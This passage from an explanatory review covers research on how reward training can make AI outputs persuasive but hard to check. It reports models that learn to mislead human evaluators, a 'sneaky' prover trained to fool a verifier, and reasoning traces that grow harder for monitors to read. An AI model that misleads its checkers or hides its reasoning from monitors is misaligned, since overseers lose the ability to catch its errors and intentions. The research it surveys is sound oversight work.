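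The trained model's incorrect programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed 26.8%. The later program still passed every test the evaluators thought of, although the earlier one had failed their first.

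Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Could the model have learned to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind that paper's question-answering experiment. The code cut each passage so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model saw the question and the argument but none of the passage. Training could therefore reward arguments for being plausible, but had almost no way to reward them for being correct. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer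 letter about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was a large part of the problem.

The programming experiment had a similar flaw. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write dense code that people found hard to read.

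In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time can't check every answer against a long document. They added that common training software also cuts text. The first point is fair, since many people rate answers without opening the sources, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that answers the question.

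Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human checks. Their rerun shows that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the information it needs, but not whether people would catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The original experiment is good evidence that training can make errors harder to spot, but weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF does so. The critics accept that the general risk is real and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

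### Training against a small checker

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its text hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to include several ways of solving the problem in each solution, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

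The researchers then also tried to train for legibility. They wanted the model to write correct solutions that a checker would accept (completeness), and the checker to reject every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it (soundness).

One method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to score solutions that the researchers already know are correct or incorrect. The prover is then trained against it in two roles. The "helpful" role is to write correct solutions that score well, and the "sneaky" role is to write incorrect solutions that score well. Both models start afresh in the next round, but the verifier also learns from the previous provers' solutions, including the deceptive ones.

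The reward depends on v′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +v′ | −v′ |
| Incorrect, above-average score | −v′ | +v′ |
| Any solution with an average score or lower | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution that scores below average, but only half a point for an incorrect one with a v′ of 0.5. The reward therefore prioritizes being convincing over being correct. Prioritizing correctness instead worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

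Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, the training also makes the model better at deceiving people. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so a developer couldn't release one without the other unless further training removed the sneaky behaviour.

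### What legibility costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how many more errors readers catch. On 1,000 problems, the legible model would make 400 errors and the other model 200. If readers missed 20% of the legible model's errors and 50% of the other's (both rates are invented), they would accept 80 wrong answers from the legible model and 100 from the other. The legible model leaves fewer undetected errors only if readers miss its errors at less than half the rate they miss the other model's. Readers would also get at most 600 correct answers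 instead of 800.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be too high because the prover used the same written steps to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its work into something checkable.

Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver correctly answered 57.0% of a similar set of maths problems. A "translator" then rewrote its solutions, keeping the same answer 99.8% of the time, which left the final accuracy at 56.9%. A single model that they trained in roughly Kirchner's way reached only 22.3%. But that model had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of the gap.

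The study didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though it reports that the translations grew shorter and more structured. That test matters because the translator also rewrote the 43% of solutions that were wrong. A neat layout could help people catch the mistakes, or it could just make the wrong solutions look professional and the mistakes harder to catch.

### Why a weak checker can stand in for a hurried person

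Someone with 45 seconds doesn't have time to solve the problem independently, and a small model may not be able to, so both need a solution with steps small and explicit enough to check one by one. Kirchner and colleagues were still surprised at how well legibility to the small model carried over to people. A small model can score far more solutions than people could, at much lower cost.

The verifier has to be the right size relative to the prover. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover. With a verifier that had used a ten-thousandth as much, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at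 all, and that the sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier as capable as itself. They didn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

A better verifier doesn't guarantee better human judgement. In another version, the prover wasn't assigned a role and only tried to get high scores. The verifier became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately than before. This result also came from a flawed pilot.

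Small models and hurried people also have different weaknesses. People skim, lose their place, and slow down at phrases like "not" and "fewer than half". If these phrases don't make a small verifier model less accurate, training against it doesn't penalize the prover for using them. The experiments didn't test whether training changed how often the prover used such wording.

The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school maths and much harder to find for legal advice or new research. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to write legibly in one field would also do so in others, but they trained on only one dataset.

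### How readable are current models?

Frontier models may be writing less and less like people. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines chats, coding sessions and essays for features known to slow readers down. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word sequences more often than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, such as a conversation "eating its own tail". Other examples included nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and stacks of nouns such as "horror movie soundtrack generator".

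Training that rewards correct answers and penalises length may be one reason AI writing has become harder to read. To test this, researchers trained a small model with a length penalty. The model almost always chose the shorter of two correct wordings, for instance by leaving out an optional "that" (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

This trend can be reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, although only eight of these differences were clear.

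Shorter text can save time overall even if each word takes longer to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human-written articles with AI rewrites. The rewrites had fewer words but a higher predicted reading time per word. Both studies estimated difficulty from the text itself, so they don't show how long people would take to check a claim or how many errors they would miss.

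Reasoning traces have changed in more extreme ways. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. A forum discussion, *The unintelligibility is ours*, quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

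Other results from 2025 were more encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a person could follow models' reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored well on both. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* described most frontier reasoning models as "fairly monitorable", meaning someone reading their reasoning could usually detect particular kinds of behaviour.

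The outlook has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. It bases this on two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at both, and that monitoring its reasoning was substantially less effective than monitoring that of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

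A trace can therefore be easy to read and still leave out the work that produced the answer. Even when the important steps are there, readers may not recognise them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step affected the answer, then tested whether the text alone showed which steps mattered. The text showed this reasonably well for wrong answers, but hardly at all for correct ones.

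### Should developers train for legibility?

Models may need to be trained directly for legibility because it doesn't reliably appear on its own. Kirchner's model became unreadable when it was trained only for correctness, and so did the reasoning of several later models. Some models' reasoning may be readable because of earlier training. A commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* speculates that Claude's reasoning reads naturally partly because Anthropic once trained its models' reasoning directly, and newer models learned this style from examples written by older ones.

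The main objection is that a model can learn to write reassuring reasoning without changing what it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends studying models' reasoning for signs that the models intend to misbehave. Those signs could disappear if training penalised models for showing them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, therefore advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. Kirchner and colleagues raised the same concern about their own method.

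OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained some models using scoring programs that could see the models' reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability in its models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A small amount of accidental pressure may therefore do little harm, but that is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding attractive reasoning on purpose.

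Developers can resolve part of the disagreement by treating the reasoning and the answer separately. The tenant with the lease needs an answer that is easy to compare with clause 14, and doesn't need to know how the model found the clause. A company that wants to detect bad intentions needs the original reasoning, even if it is messy. Kim and Lee's design could serve both, since it trains the translator to write checkable answers and leaves the solver's reasoning alone.

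Deciding what to reward is harder when nobody knows the right answer, because the developer may have to rely on a checker's approval, which a model can earn with answers that only look right. To test for this, the developer can have people check new answers from the model before and after training, using questions where the developer already knows which answers are wrong. If people approve more answers after training but catch a smaller share of the wrong ones, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the training has made the answers more persuasive and harder to check.
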